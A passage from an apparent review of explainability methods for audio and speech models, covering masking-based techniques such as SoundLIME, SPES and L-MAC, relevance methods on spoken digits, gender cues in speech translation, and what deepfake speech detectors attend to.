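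For seven of the first eight excerpts, no segment appeared in all five explanations. Random sampling caused some of this disagreement, because explanations that used the dataset's lowest value as the filling also varied between runs. The researchers dropped that filling and compared the other four on 1,800 excerpts. The explanations still differed, and those based on noise often shared no segments with those based on zero.

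To get repeatable explanations, Mishra and colleagues used 70,000 random masks per excerpt. Ten segments allow only 1,024 different masks, so they could have tried each mask once, with much less computation and no sampling error except from the random noise.

They then built excerpts with singing in exactly three of the ten time segments, and kept the 656 in which the model detected the singing. The table shows how often SoundLIME identified the right segments. The last row shows the results expected from choosing three segments at random.

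| Filling | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt's average | 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Random noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Excerpt's lowest value | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 18.3% |

The lowest value is the closest to silence, and it did worst. The other three differ little if two correct segments are enough. The percentages depend on more than the filling. The test assumes that the model relies on the segments with singing, but the model's predictions were probably less accurate than usual because the singing in these excerpts had no accompaniment, unlike the music used in training.

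The ranking may not hold for other models. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, masked parts of waveforms with zeros or noise and compared the explanations with the known positions of sounds. Noise worked better for a model that counts drum beats, and zeros worked better for one that detects speech, music and dogs. For a model that detects the word "little", both worked almost perfectly. Anyone explaining a new model needs to try several ways of filling the masked parts, preferably on recordings where the position of the evidence is known.

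### Variable length and sequence output

Image classifiers usually work with pictures of one size, so an explanation method can cut each picture into the same number of patches. Cutting every recording into 100 patches would make the patches of a 20-second recording ten times as large as those of a two-second one, and the explanation much coarser. SPES therefore uses more patches for longer recordings. But going from 100 patches to 1,000 raises the number of possible masks from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so beyond a certain length SPES stops adding patches and makes them larger instead.

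The output can be even harder to handle. With a command classifier, a method can explain the highest score. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) returns a transcript, which most current models produce one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a transcript y for a recording x is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

One solution is to explain each output token separately. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) produces a map of the whole spectrogram for every token. If "turn on the kitchen lights" has seven tokens, that makes seven maps of 16,000 scores each, or 112,000 scores in total. Users ask about words, however, so *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) combines token probabilities before explaining why a model chose one word instead of another.

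Each token also depends on the earlier ones. After "turn on the kitchen", a model may predict "lights" even if the audio for that word is missing, so the earlier text is another redundant cue. SPES scores both the audio and the earlier tokens, but masks them separately because this gave more accurate maps in preliminary tests than masking them together. But if the audio and the text are each enough to predict "lights", masking one at a time makes both look unimportant, as in the example with two cues.

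Another solution is to explain the transcript as a whole. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, look for a minimal set of audio frames sufficient to produce it. A classifier's label either changes or doesn't, but this method needs a rule for deciding when two transcripts count as the same. If masking makes the model omit "the", a position-by-position comparison finds three of the five words wrong, although only one is missing. That error would be harmless to a voice assistant, while changing "on" to "off" would reverse the command.

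### Which features to explain

*Explainability for Speech Models*, a position paper by Fucci and colleagues, proposes principles for choosing among these features. It distinguishes an explanation's richness (which dimensions of sound it covers) from its granularity (how small its units are).

On richness, the paper argues that an explanation should cover every dimension the model receives, especially time and frequency. It criticises earlier work by Wu and others for explaining two speech recognisers by marking parts of the waveform, although one recogniser received spectrograms and the other MFCCs. Such an explanation shows when something important happened but not at which frequency. For example, the paper cites a model that classifies speakers by gender, in which the low frequencies associated with pitch had higher scores. Marking parts of the waveform could not have shown this. The paper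 prefers spectrograms to MFCCs because people can connect them with known properties of speech, but admits that this still takes expertise.

A model that receives waveforms can still be explained in terms of frequency. Shen and colleagues put a step in front of a waveform model that converts a spectrogram back into a waveform, which let them attribute the model's predictions to spectrogram cells. Fucci and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic in considering such explanations out of reach for waveform models. They suggest other techniques, such as changing the pitch, speaking rate or background noise and observing the output.

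The advice on granularity is to score the smallest units first, then use forced alignment to combine the scores into phonemes or words. Models process speech in short frames, and nobody knows whether speech recognisers rely on stretches shorter or longer than a word, so an explanation that starts from words assumes without evidence that the word is the right unit. Scores for small units can also be combined in different ways for different readers, and they can show which part of a word mattered, which a single score for the word cannot.

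Combined scores, however, may not measure the effect of the whole word. Suppose "lights" contains two cues and either is enough for the model to recognise it. Occlusion gives each cue a score of 0 because the other cue remains, so the word's total is 0, yet masking the whole word would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values do give the right total, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but nobody can calculate them exactly for 16,000 cells. The paper doesn't test its advice. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on spoken commands, masking whole words gave more repeatable results than combining fine-grained scores. SPES, which comes from the same research group, masks patches of neighbouring cells with similar energy. These patches are smaller than words, but masking one can remove much of a formant.

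## Explaining speech models by altering the audio

### Equal slices of time or frequency

Equal slices of time are the easiest parts of a recording to alter because cutting them doesn't require a transcript. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, introduced SoundLIME, which can divide a recording by time, frequency or both. To explain why a classifier detected singing in a one-second excerpt of music, they cut the excerpt into ten slices of 100 milliseconds, ran LIME with 1,000 random masks and highlighted the three slices with the largest weights. People can listen to these slices, though shorter ones are hard to hear clearly.

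The researchers used the method to compare a decision tree, which was right on 71.4% of excerpts, with a random forest, which was right on 76.3%. In two excerpts, singing filled four of the ten slices and instruments played in the rest. The method highlighted three slices per excerpt for each model. For the tree, one of the three contained singing in each excerpt, which is about what a random choice would give. For the forest, two contained singing in one excerpt and all three did in the other. The researchers suspected that the tree was responding to the sudden start of instrumental notes. Two excerpts are not much evidence, but they gave a reason to doubt the tree that was not apparent from its accuracy.

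A thousand masks may also be too few. In their 2020 study of a neural network, Mishra and colleagues ran SoundLIME five times on each excerpt and counted the different slices across the five resulting lists of three. Identical lists would give a count of three, but the median count fell to four only with about 50,000 masks or more.

Bolaños and colleagues also use slices of 100 milliseconds, but they mask blocks of neighbouring slices, which makes it easier to hide a whole sound. If each slice were masked independently with probability one half, only one mask in 32 would completely hide a sound that lasts five slices.

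### Turning a transcript into a label

LIME needs a number for every altered recording, but a speech recogniser returns a sentence. In their framework for explaining automatic speech recognition (ASR), Wu and colleagues compare each new transcript with the original and label it "correct" (1) or "incorrect" (0). They tried two methods of comparison.

The first is the word error rate, the standard measure of accuracy in speech recognition:

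WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the reference

Wu and colleagues counted a transcript as correct only if its WER was zero. If the original is "turn on the kitchen lights", then "turn on kitchen lights" and "turn off the kitchen lights" are both incorrect, each with a WER of 1/5. The second measure uses a language model to turn the original and new transcripts into vectors, and accepts the new one if their cosine similarity is high enough (0.5 in the main tests). This measure would probably accept the transcript without "the", but it might also accept the one with "off", because it shares four of its five words with the original.

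Once every altered recording has a label, LIME can rank the frames, which here are 32 milliseconds long. Wu and colleagues also adapted two other ranking methods. Fault localisation, which comes from software testing, counts the correct and incorrect transcripts when a given frame is masked and when it is not. The causal method gives a stretch of audio a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other stretches that must be masked before masking this one changes the label. It suits speech in principle, because it assigns responsibility to redundant cues. If either of two cues is enough to preserve the label, k is 1 and the responsibility is ½ for each, whereas occlusion gives both zero.

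All three methods then add frames in order of rank, with everything else silenced, until the recogniser returns a correct transcript. The added frames are the explanation. In a test on 100 recordings and three recognisers, the causal explanations were not very informative under the strict WER rule, because they contained 92% of the frames on average. Explanations from fault localisation with the vector measure contained 56%.

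The researchers also measured how far explanations for different recognisers agreed, and reported 74% for fault localisation with the vector measure. Two random selections, each containing 56% of the frames, would overlap by about 56%, so the agreement is better than chance but less impressive than it looks. It also isn't evidence of faithfulness, because different recognisers may rely on different frames.

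### Locating phonemes

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested LIME on TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which linguists marked by hand where each phoneme begins and ends. They took the same sentence from all 630 speakers and used LIME to explain every phoneme in a phoneme recogniser's output. For each altered recording, the label was 1 if the phoneme was still in its place in the output and 0 if it was not. They then used the hand-marked times to check whether the segment where the speaker produced the phoneme was among the top one, three or five in LIME's ranking.

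One study compared plain LIME with two variants that mask only a few neighbouring segments at a time, inside a window that slides along the recording. The variants are based on the idea that distant sounds rarely affect a phoneme, so masking them wastes queries.

| Method | Segments | In top one | In top three | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Marked by hand | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME-WS (sliding window) | Marked by hand | 49% | 76% | 83% |
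| LIME-TS (sliding window) | 70 milliseconds each | 86% | 96% | 97% |

A random ranking put the right segment in the top three at most 12% of the time. Plain LIME and LIME-TS differ by 34 points in the top-three column. The window accounts for 14 of those points, and the change of segments accounts for the other 20.

The scoring accounts for part of those 20 points. Nearly 40% of the phonemes overlap more than one 70-millisecond segment, usually two, and LIME-TS gets credit if any of those segments ranks high enough. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. It can't explain the whole score, though, because even with full marks for all of those phonemes, LIME-TS must have ranked the right segment first for at least three quarters of the others to reach 86% overall. Equal segments also make the task easier because a very short phoneme can share its segment with a neighbour, and the test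 does not require LIME-TS to tell them apart.

All the methods did worse on women's voices than on men's (54% against 62% in the top three for plain LIME). Wu and colleagues attribute this to the recogniser's training data, in which 70% of the speakers were men. If so, the recogniser may rely on other parts of the signal when a woman speaks, and the test would count a faithful explanation as a mistake.

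*Listening with Attention* (2026) objects that the windowed method needs manual segmentation and many altered recordings. The first objection applies to LIME-WS but not to LIME-TS, which was designed for recordings without manual segmentation. The paper also warns that crude masking can break the continuity of speech.

Forced alignment makes it possible to mask phonemes without marking them by hand. *Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking* (2026) describes a procedure for consonants:

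1. Cut each word out of its sentence and transcribe it alone. Keep it only if the transcript is right.
2. Replace one consonant with silence, along with a small margin on either side.
3. Transcribe the word again and record whether the recogniser now gets it wrong.

Cutting the word out of its sentence prevents the recogniser from predicting it from context, and the margin removes traces of the consonant in neighbouring sounds. Both steps reduce the redundancy that makes single cues look unimportant. The paper treats the result as an upper limit on what the consonant contributes, because real mispronunciations usually preserve some of its sound.

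### Words

Phonemes are useful for studying a recogniser, but the user of a voice assistant is more likely to ask which words mattered. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024) uses an automatic transcriber to find when each word begins and ends, then silences words in the waveform. The method either silences one word at a time, which is occlusion, or uses LIME with 1,000 random combinations of silenced words.

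The main example is the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The classifier, a version of the speech network wav2vec 2.0, makes three predictions about it: the action is "increase", the object is "heat" and the location is "bedroom". Each prediction gets its own scores.

| Prediction | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
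| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The largest score in each row belongs to the word a person would choose. Some other scores are odd. "The" counts slightly more towards "increase" than "turn" does, and "heat" has a substantial effect on the location. The scores for "bedroom" add up to 1.415, although a probability can't fall by more than 1. The scores therefore show which words mattered more, but they do not divide the prediction among the words.

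To test faithfulness, Pastor and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A large drop means that the words were important. They also tried keeping only those words. A small drop then means that the words were nearly enough on their own to produce the prediction. The table compares LIME with random scores.

| Prediction | Top words masked: LIME | Top words masked: random | Only top words kept: LIME | Only top words kept: random |
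|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (English) | 0.638 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.483 |
| Object (English) | 0.663 | 0.251 | 0.077 | 0.447 |
| Location (English) | 0.481 | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0.338 |
| Intent (Italian) | 0.723 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.558 |
| Emotion (English) | 0.484 | 0.274 | 0.264 | 0.454 |

Occlusion came within 0.05 of LIME in every case, so for short commands there is little reason to run LIME's 1,000 queries. Both methods were clearly better than random scores. But the test silences words just as the explanations do, and Pastor and colleagues admit that the two are therefore not independent. Removing words in another way might give smaller differences. When only the top words remain, the result is weakest for emotion, probably because much of the evidence for emotion is in how the whole sentence sounds.

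They also ran a user study with 35 people who knew some machine learning. All 35 preferred the LIME explanations to random ones in every example. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated the plausibility of the explanations at 3.13 for English and 3.37 for Italian. The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the classifier would do.

The word-level explanations of Pastor and colleagues cannot show whether silence affects a classification, because they leave out pauses and the silence at either end of a recording. Pastor and colleagues assume that parts without words do not matter. This may be true for voice commands, but in deepfake detection the opening silence was one of the strongest cues.

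### Ways of speaking

Pastor and colleagues cover some of what words miss by altering the whole recording. They speed it up or slow it down by up to 45%, shift its pitch by up to five semitones, add noise at 11 levels, and simulate the echo of five rooms. The score for a property is the average drop in probability over all the altered copies:

r(x, p) = (1/t) Σ [ f(x) − f(x̃) ]

Here f is the probability of the predicted class, x̃ is a copy of the recording x in which property p has changed, and t is the number of copies. The table gives the scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat" and the averages for the dataset it comes from, whose test set has 3,793 recordings.

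| Change | Action | Object | Location | Average action | Average object | Average location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Slower | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lower pitch | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Higher pitch | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reverberation | 0.56 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Noise | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

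On average, noise affects the object most and the location least. For this command it is the other way round, so the averages would mislead anyone asking why the assistant misheard "bedroom" in a noisy kitchen.

The scores also depend on which alterations the researchers chose. Nine of the 11 noise levels have a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels or lower, the range in which the predictions for this command began to change. More levels with quieter noise would have lowered the score for noise. A high score for noise shows that the classifier is fragile, but it doesn't explain the classifier's prediction.

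A speech classifier's prediction can depend on pitch and speed, especially when it is classifying emotions. In one recording, an actor said "It's really romantic" while laughing, and the classifier labelled it "happy" with a probability of 0.95. No word scored above 0.24, but lowering the pitch scored 0.82. A shift of only half a semitone, or about 3% in frequency, cut the probability to 0.33. This effect is suspiciously large for such a small change, and the pitch-shifting software may have contributed by distorting the audio. But distortion should also have lowered the probability when the pitch was raised, and raising the pitch scored only 0.26.

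The pattern roughly held in larger samples. Across 50 recordings labelled "happy", the classifier was sensitive to both pitch and speed. Across 50 labelled "sad", it was sensitive to speed but hardly to pitch.

### Patches of a spectrogram

Neither words nor whole-recording changes can show which frequencies a model used at a given moment. SPES, the method that Fucci and colleagues developed for speech recognition and speech translation, masks small patches of the spectrogram instead. It works as follows:

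1. Group neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, using a clustering algorithm from image processing. Do this three times, with about 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio. In a two-second command with 16,000 cells, the patches have between 13 and 20 cells on average.
2. Make 20,000 altered spectrograms. In each, mask every patch with a probability of one half.
3. For each token of the transcript, compare the model's output probabilities before and after masking.
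4. Give each cell the average change over all the masks that hid it.
5. Do the same for the earlier tokens of the transcript, with 2,000 masks that each hide about 40% of them.
6. Rescale both sets of scores together to run from 0 to 1, so that a reader can see whether a token depended more on the audio or on the preceding text.

About half of the recording is missing every time, so even a patch of background noise gets a high average in step 4. The useful measure is how far a patch's average lies above the others.

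Step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two whole distributions P and Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, of which the English model has 8,000. Suppose the model gives "lights", "light" and "night" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and masking a patch changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of "lights" stays the same, but the divergence is 0.42. Fucci and colleagues want to count such changes because recognisers usually keep several candidate transcripts, and a token that looks unlikely at first may end up in the final one. The drawback is that the explanation of "lights" marks the patch in this example as important, although the patch only helps separate "light" from "night".

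To measure faithfulness, Fucci and colleagues removed the highest-scoring cells in steps of 5% and tracked how fast the output got worse. They used word error rate for recognition and BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, for translation. A more faithful explanation therefore gives a higher word error rate or a lower BLEU score. They also measured the size of each explanation by how many cells scored above a series of thresholds, with fewer cells meaning a more compact explanation.

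The table compares SPES with two baselines. One masks single cells of the spectrogram instead of patches, and the other, Bubble Noise, covers the spectrogram with noise except inside randomly placed ellipses. The remaining rows show the results of changing one part of SPES.

| Method | Recognition, deletion (higher is better) | Recognition, size | German translation, deletion (lower is better) | German translation, size |
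|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 71.39 | 47.85 | 8.79 | 48.53 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.02 | 36.92 | 10.85 | 43.89 |
| SPES | 92.54 | 29.71 | 2.34 | 29.28 |
| SPES with one patch size | 92.22 | 29.94 | 2.49 | 29.62 |
| SPES with the same number of patches for any length | 92.37 | 30.45 | 2.35 | 31.10 |
| SPES with a regular grid | 90.73 | 33.31 | 2.84 | 33.09 |
| SPES with the token's own probability instead of the divergence | 87.44 | 29.85 | 4.76 | 30.98 |

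Results for Spanish translation followed the same pattern.

Judging by the table, grouping cells at all seems to have been the most important decision, although Fucci and colleagues emphasise the divergence and the clustering. The single-cell baseline uses the same number of masks and the same divergence as SPES. Replacing single cells with the squares of a plain grid adds about 19 points in recognition, and shaping the patches around the sounds adds fewer than two more. This fits the argument that a model can reconstruct a phoneme from whichever scattered cells remain.

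The comparison with Bubble Noise is less fair, because that method is slow and had only 1,000 masks. When SPES also had 1,000, its deletion score in recognition fell to 75.22, so about 17 of its 27.5 points of advantage came from the extra masks. Its explanations were then slightly larger than those of Bubble Noise (39.54 against 36.92). With much bigger patches (20 to 60 per second), SPES's deletion score rose to 79.71 and the size of its explanations fell to 26.91. Large patches are therefore the better choice when only a small number of masks can be run.

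The maps are also consistent with phonetics. In explanations of the word "so", scores were high at frequencies above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of [s] has most of its energy. Scores for "no" peaked near 300 Hz, which matches the murmur of [n]. Some tokens had no clear region in the spectrogram. Question marks, for instance, often depended mainly on an earlier "what" in the transcript, which makes sense because they have no sound of their own.

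*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* calls SPES the state of the art for models that produce text one token at a time, and judges attention weights against it. The deletion test supports that choice, but not conclusively, because it sets cells to zero just as SPES does.

### Why this word and not another

SPES explains all aspects of a token together. If a model translates "I am curious" into Italian as "curiosa", the map mostly shows where the speaker said "curious", not why the model chose the feminine form over the masculine "curioso". *The Unheard Alternative* adapts SPES to explain why a model produced a target word t instead of an alternative f, called the foil.

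The usual approach for text models subtracts the change in the foil's probability from the change in the target's. With p for the original probabilities and p̃ for those after masking, the score is

difference = [ p(t) − p̃(t) ] − [ p(f) − p̃(f) ]

The paper uses the target's share of the two probabilities instead:

relative = p(t) / [ p(t) + p(f) ] − p̃(t) / [ p̃(t) + p̃(f) ]

Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 0.60 and "curioso" 0.02. Masking the word "curious" divides both probabilities by ten, while masking a cue to the speaker's gender lowers "curiosa" to 0.40 and raises "curioso" to 0.20.

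| What the mask hides | p̃(curiosa) | p̃(curioso) | Difference | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "curious" | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.52 | 0 |
| A cue to gender | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The difference ranks the word first, even though hiding it did not change the balance between the two forms. The relative score identifies the cue to gender.

Multiplying token probabilities to get the probability of a word can give the wrong result when the word is also the beginning of a longer one. The Italian "studente" (a male student) is the beginning of "studentessa" (a female student), so its tokens are also likely when the model is about to produce the feminine form. The paper corrects for this by including the probability that a new word starts next. In tests, the correction made little difference.

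The case study used talks in which speakers describe themselves with words that have no gender in English but need one in French, Italian or Spanish. The researchers removed the highest-scoring cells, then measured how often the model still produced either the masculine or the feminine form (coverage) and how often those remaining forms had switched gender (flip rate). In French, removing the top 2% of cells by the difference score brought coverage below 20%, so those cells were needed to translate the word at all. With the relative score, coverage stayed above 30% even after they removed 20% of cells. Removing the top 5% by the relative score switched more than 70% of the remaining feminine forms to masculine, but only about 30% of masculine forms ever switched to feminine.

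The paper suggests that the model produces masculine forms by default, without needing a cue, so deleting parts of the audio cannot change them. This is plausible, but it weakens the evidence from the feminine forms. If the model defaults to the masculine whenever the audio is poor, removing other cells might also switch some feminine forms to masculine. Removing the same number of cells at random would show how many.

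In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used the method to find out which cues matter. They first set the output of the model's audio-processing component to zero. Without this output, the model gave the masculine form an average share of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the language. The complete model often gave the feminine form the larger share instead. In one example, the model without audio gave the masculine "diventato" ("become") a share of 0.85, while the complete model gave the feminine "diventata" a share of 0.99.

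Removing up to 20% of the cells flipped the gender in 37% to 47% of the examples. In 36% to 46% of these, depending on the language, the highest-scoring word in the recording was "I". Relying on "I" makes sense, since the word shows that the speaker is talking about themselves, and the speaker's voice carries cues to gender. A second type of model, which was much worse at choosing the right gender, relied on "I" and similar words less often.

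Conti and colleagues also found that the scores were highest between 350 and 2,500 Hz, where the first two formants lie, and not in the range of the voice's basic pitch, 80 to 350 Hz. Researchers had generally assumed that translation models infer gender from pitch. The peaks were at higher frequencies for feminine forms than for masculine ones, much as women's formants are higher than men's. Conti and colleagues conclude that changing the pitch alone would not be enough to disguise a speaker's gender.

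That conclusion seems right, but the maps do not show that pitch is unimportant. Nearly every flip also involved removing cells in the pitch range. Pitch also sets the spacing of the harmonics, which extend well into the formant range, so some of the evidence there may be about pitch. Shifting the pitch while keeping the formants in place, and then the reverse, would separate their effects.

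## Explaining single speech predictions from inside the model

### Spoken digits

In an earlier study, *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) also examined whether a model uses pitch to classify a speaker's gender, but they looked for the answer inside the network. They collected AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings in which 60 people say each English digit from zero to nine 50 times. They trained networks to recognise either the digit or the speaker's gender, from either a spectrogram or a waveform, and tested them on new speakers. The spectrogram networks were right about 96% of the time on both tasks, and the waveform networks were right 93% of the time on digits and 92% on gender.

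The researchers then used LRP to score the spectrogram cells or waveform samples for each prediction. For the same recording of "zero", the digit network and the gender network had different relevance maps. The gender map was concentrated at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the voice's pitch and its lowest harmonics. The digit maps were harder to interpret, and the researchers couldn't link them to phonemes.

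To test the idea about pitch, they stretched or compressed the frequency axis so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's, and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20%. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was mostly choosing the opposite gender, as the hypothesis predicted. But stretching the axis also moves the formants, which Conti and colleagues later found to matter more than the basic pitch range in translation models, so the test can't show whether this network used pitch or formants.

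Setting 1% of the waveform network's input samples to zero reduced its digit accuracy from 92.5% to 77% when the samples were those with the highest LRP relevance, to 85% when they were the loudest, and to 92% when they were chosen at random. The loudest samples are the fairest comparison because the relevant samples were mostly loud too. Choosing samples by LRP relevance still lowered accuracy by 8 points more than choosing them by loudness.

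The waveform maps showed no relevance for the zeros that padded each recording to one second, which Becker and colleagues found plausible. But under the basic LRP rule, a sample with the value zero contributes nothing and so cannot receive relevance. The maps would have been blank there even if the network had relied on the length of the silence.

Relevance scores for waveform samples also don't show which frequencies matter. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues address this in *Explainable AI for Audio via Virtual Inspection Layers* by adding a layer that turns the signal into a more readable representation. Existing methods can then attribute relevance to that representation.

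### Explanations meant to be heard

Later work on AudioMNIST proposed audible heatmaps, which may be easier to interpret than visual ones, according to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026). L-MAC, which Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, introduced, trains a second network to produce the sound that a listener should hear:

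1. Run the classifier on a recording and pass its four deepest sets of activations to the second network, the decoder.
2. The decoder returns a mask M, which states how much of each cell of the spectrogram X to keep.
3. Multiply X by M and convert the result back into sound, taking the phase (the position of each wave in its cycle) from the original recording.

Many classifiers use mel spectrograms, which lose too much detail to be converted back to audio exactly. L-MAC avoids this by masking an ordinary spectrogram and computing the classifier's features from the result.

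The decoder's training minimises

λ_in · L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − λ_out · L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + λ_s · Σ|M|

Here y is the class that the classifier f predicted, whether or not it is correct, L is minus the logarithm of the probability of y, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. The first term rewards a mask whose kept part still produces the prediction, and the second rewards one whose discarded part does not. If both terms have a weight of 1, and the kept part gives y a probability of 0.9 and the discarded part 0.05, the two terms sum to 0.11 − 3.00 = −2.89. If both parts give 0.5, they sum to 0.

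Paissan and colleagues say the second term encourages smaller masks. That seems wrong, because a mask that keeps the whole recording leaves only silence in the discarded part and so does well on both terms. The mask must stay small mainly because of the size penalty at the end.

L-MAC was tested on a classifier for 50 kinds of environmental sound, such as dogs and rain, not on a speech classifier. In the test closest to speech, each recording was mixed with audio of a person talking. The table includes Listen-to-Interpret (L2I), an earlier method that also trains a decoder.

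| Method | Average size of mask | Same class when only the selected part remains | More confident when only the selected part remains | Drop in score when the selected part is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 5% | 83% | 71% | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 22% | 73% | 20% | 0.28 |
| L2I | 16% | 18% | 2% | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | Under 1% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.11 |
| Whole recording | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.35 |

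Removing the 5% that L-MAC selected lowered the score almost as much as removing everything. The comparison with Grad-CAM is the most informative because L-MAC did better with a much smaller mask. Integrated Gradients kept so little sound that it had little chance of doing well. The columns also measure nearly the same things that L-MAC's decoder was trained to optimise, which gives L-MAC an advantage over methods without that training.

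Fifteen people also listened to explanations of nine recordings by different methods and rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the predicted class, taking sound quality into account. On four recordings from L2I's website, L-MAC averaged 59 and L2I 55. On five new mixtures, L-MAC averaged 64 and L2I 51. Extra training for sound quality raised L-MAC's averages to up to 64 on the website recordings and 67 on the new mixtures, but made its explanations somewhat less faithful. Because the listeners knew the predicted class but not how the classifier had reached it, their ratings measure plausibility.

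L-MAC is hard to place on the local/global axis because each mask explains one prediction, but the decoder learned to make masks from a whole dataset. LIME, by contrast, explains each recording without using any others. A tendency that L-MAC's decoder learned in training can affect every explanation, and the user may mistake it for a tendency of the classifier. Yet the decoder isn't a global explanation, because it is another network that people can't read. It also works for only one classifier, so retraining the classifier requires training a new decoder.

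### What deepfake detectors respond to

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) examined three detectors built on the pretrained speech network WavLM. They applied Integrated Gradients to WavLM's embeddings, the vectors it computes for every 20 milliseconds of audio, and added up the attributions at each moment. Their baseline was the average embedding of genuine speech, because an all-zero vector would be unlike anything the detectors had processed.

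Three researchers then spent about 40 person-hours on 100 recordings from ASVspoof 5, a large dataset of genuine and synthetic speech. They listened to the places with the highest attributions and noted what they found, such as a breath, a silence or a distorted phoneme. To check the results, Staněk and colleagues masked some of these cues throughout the test set. The middle columns show the equal error rate, with the threshold reset after each change. The last column keeps the original threshold.

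| Detector | Main cues | Error, unchanged | Error, silence masked | Error, loud phonemes masked | Fakes accepted, silence masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Unusually clean silence, sudden changes in background noise | 4.06% | 5.08% | 17.81% | 99.99% |
| CA-MHFA | Brief faults in phonemes, especially hissing ones such as [s] | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.17% | 5.50% |
| SLS | Word endings without natural reverberation, missing frequencies | 3.98% | 4.54% | 4.03% | 47.01% |

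Masking silence meant replacing most of its embedding with that of average genuine silence. AASIST then accepted nearly every fake, which Staněk and colleagues take to confirm that it depends on non-speech regions. But its equal error rate rose by only one point, so with a new threshold it could still separate fakes from genuine speech. Silence strongly affects AASIST's score, but the detector evidently uses other evidence too.

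The phoneme test fits the annotations less well, because it worsened the performance of AASIST but not that of CA-MHFA, the model that supposedly relies on phonemes. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST treated the edits as signs of a fake. In that case it should mainly have rejected more genuine recordings, but the larger change was in the share of fakes it accepted, which rose from 4% to 22%. They also suggest that CA-MHFA switched to other consonants. This is plausible, because [s] is usually quieter than a vowel and the mask covered only the loudest sounds.

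The evidence for a shared weakness is stronger. All three detectors tended to label heavily compressed genuine recordings as fake. When the researchers evened out the loudness of every recording to imitate compression, the detectors rejected 8–12% of genuine speech, up from 4–5%.

In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) replaced the human annotators with software, which let them cover all 680,774 test recordings in ASVspoof 5. Their detector also uses WavLM. For each recording, they computed one Grad-CAM curve for "fake" and one for "genuine". They transcribed the recording automatically, used forced alignment to find the phonemes, and averaged each curve within each phoneme and pause.

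The phonemes with high scores depended on which of 16 systems had made the fake. The effect was strongest for the vowel in "go", where the system accounted for 13.5% of the variation in scores, followed by the vowels in "bed" and "my" and the consonants [s] and [f]. These are medium effects on the paper's scale, and most of the variation comes from something else. Pauses received between 7% and 25% of the attribution, depending on the system. The most important phonemes also varied between speakers.

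Support for "genuine" peaked near the boundaries between phonemes, and support for "fake" peaked inside the phonemes. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the detector recognises human speech by its transitions. However, the median distance from a boundary was only 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than one WavLM frame, so small alignment errors could affect this result.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM does not establish causes, that transcription and alignment may fail on strongly synthetic speech, and that another detector might use other cues. The last concern is serious because Staněk and colleagues found that three detectors built on the same speech network used different cues. Taylor and colleagues leave phoneme-removal tests for future work.

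Both studies are also limited because they explain embeddings instead of audio. WavLM's attention layers combine information from the whole recording, so the vector at an [s] partly reflects sounds elsewhere. A high score there means the detector relied on that vector, but the fault may be elsewhere in the recording.

### Matching words to moments in the audio

LEAF-X, the method in *Listening with Attention*, gives every token that a speech recogniser writes a set of scores over the audio frames that add up to 1. It starts from the attention weights, which come in several sets per layer, called heads:

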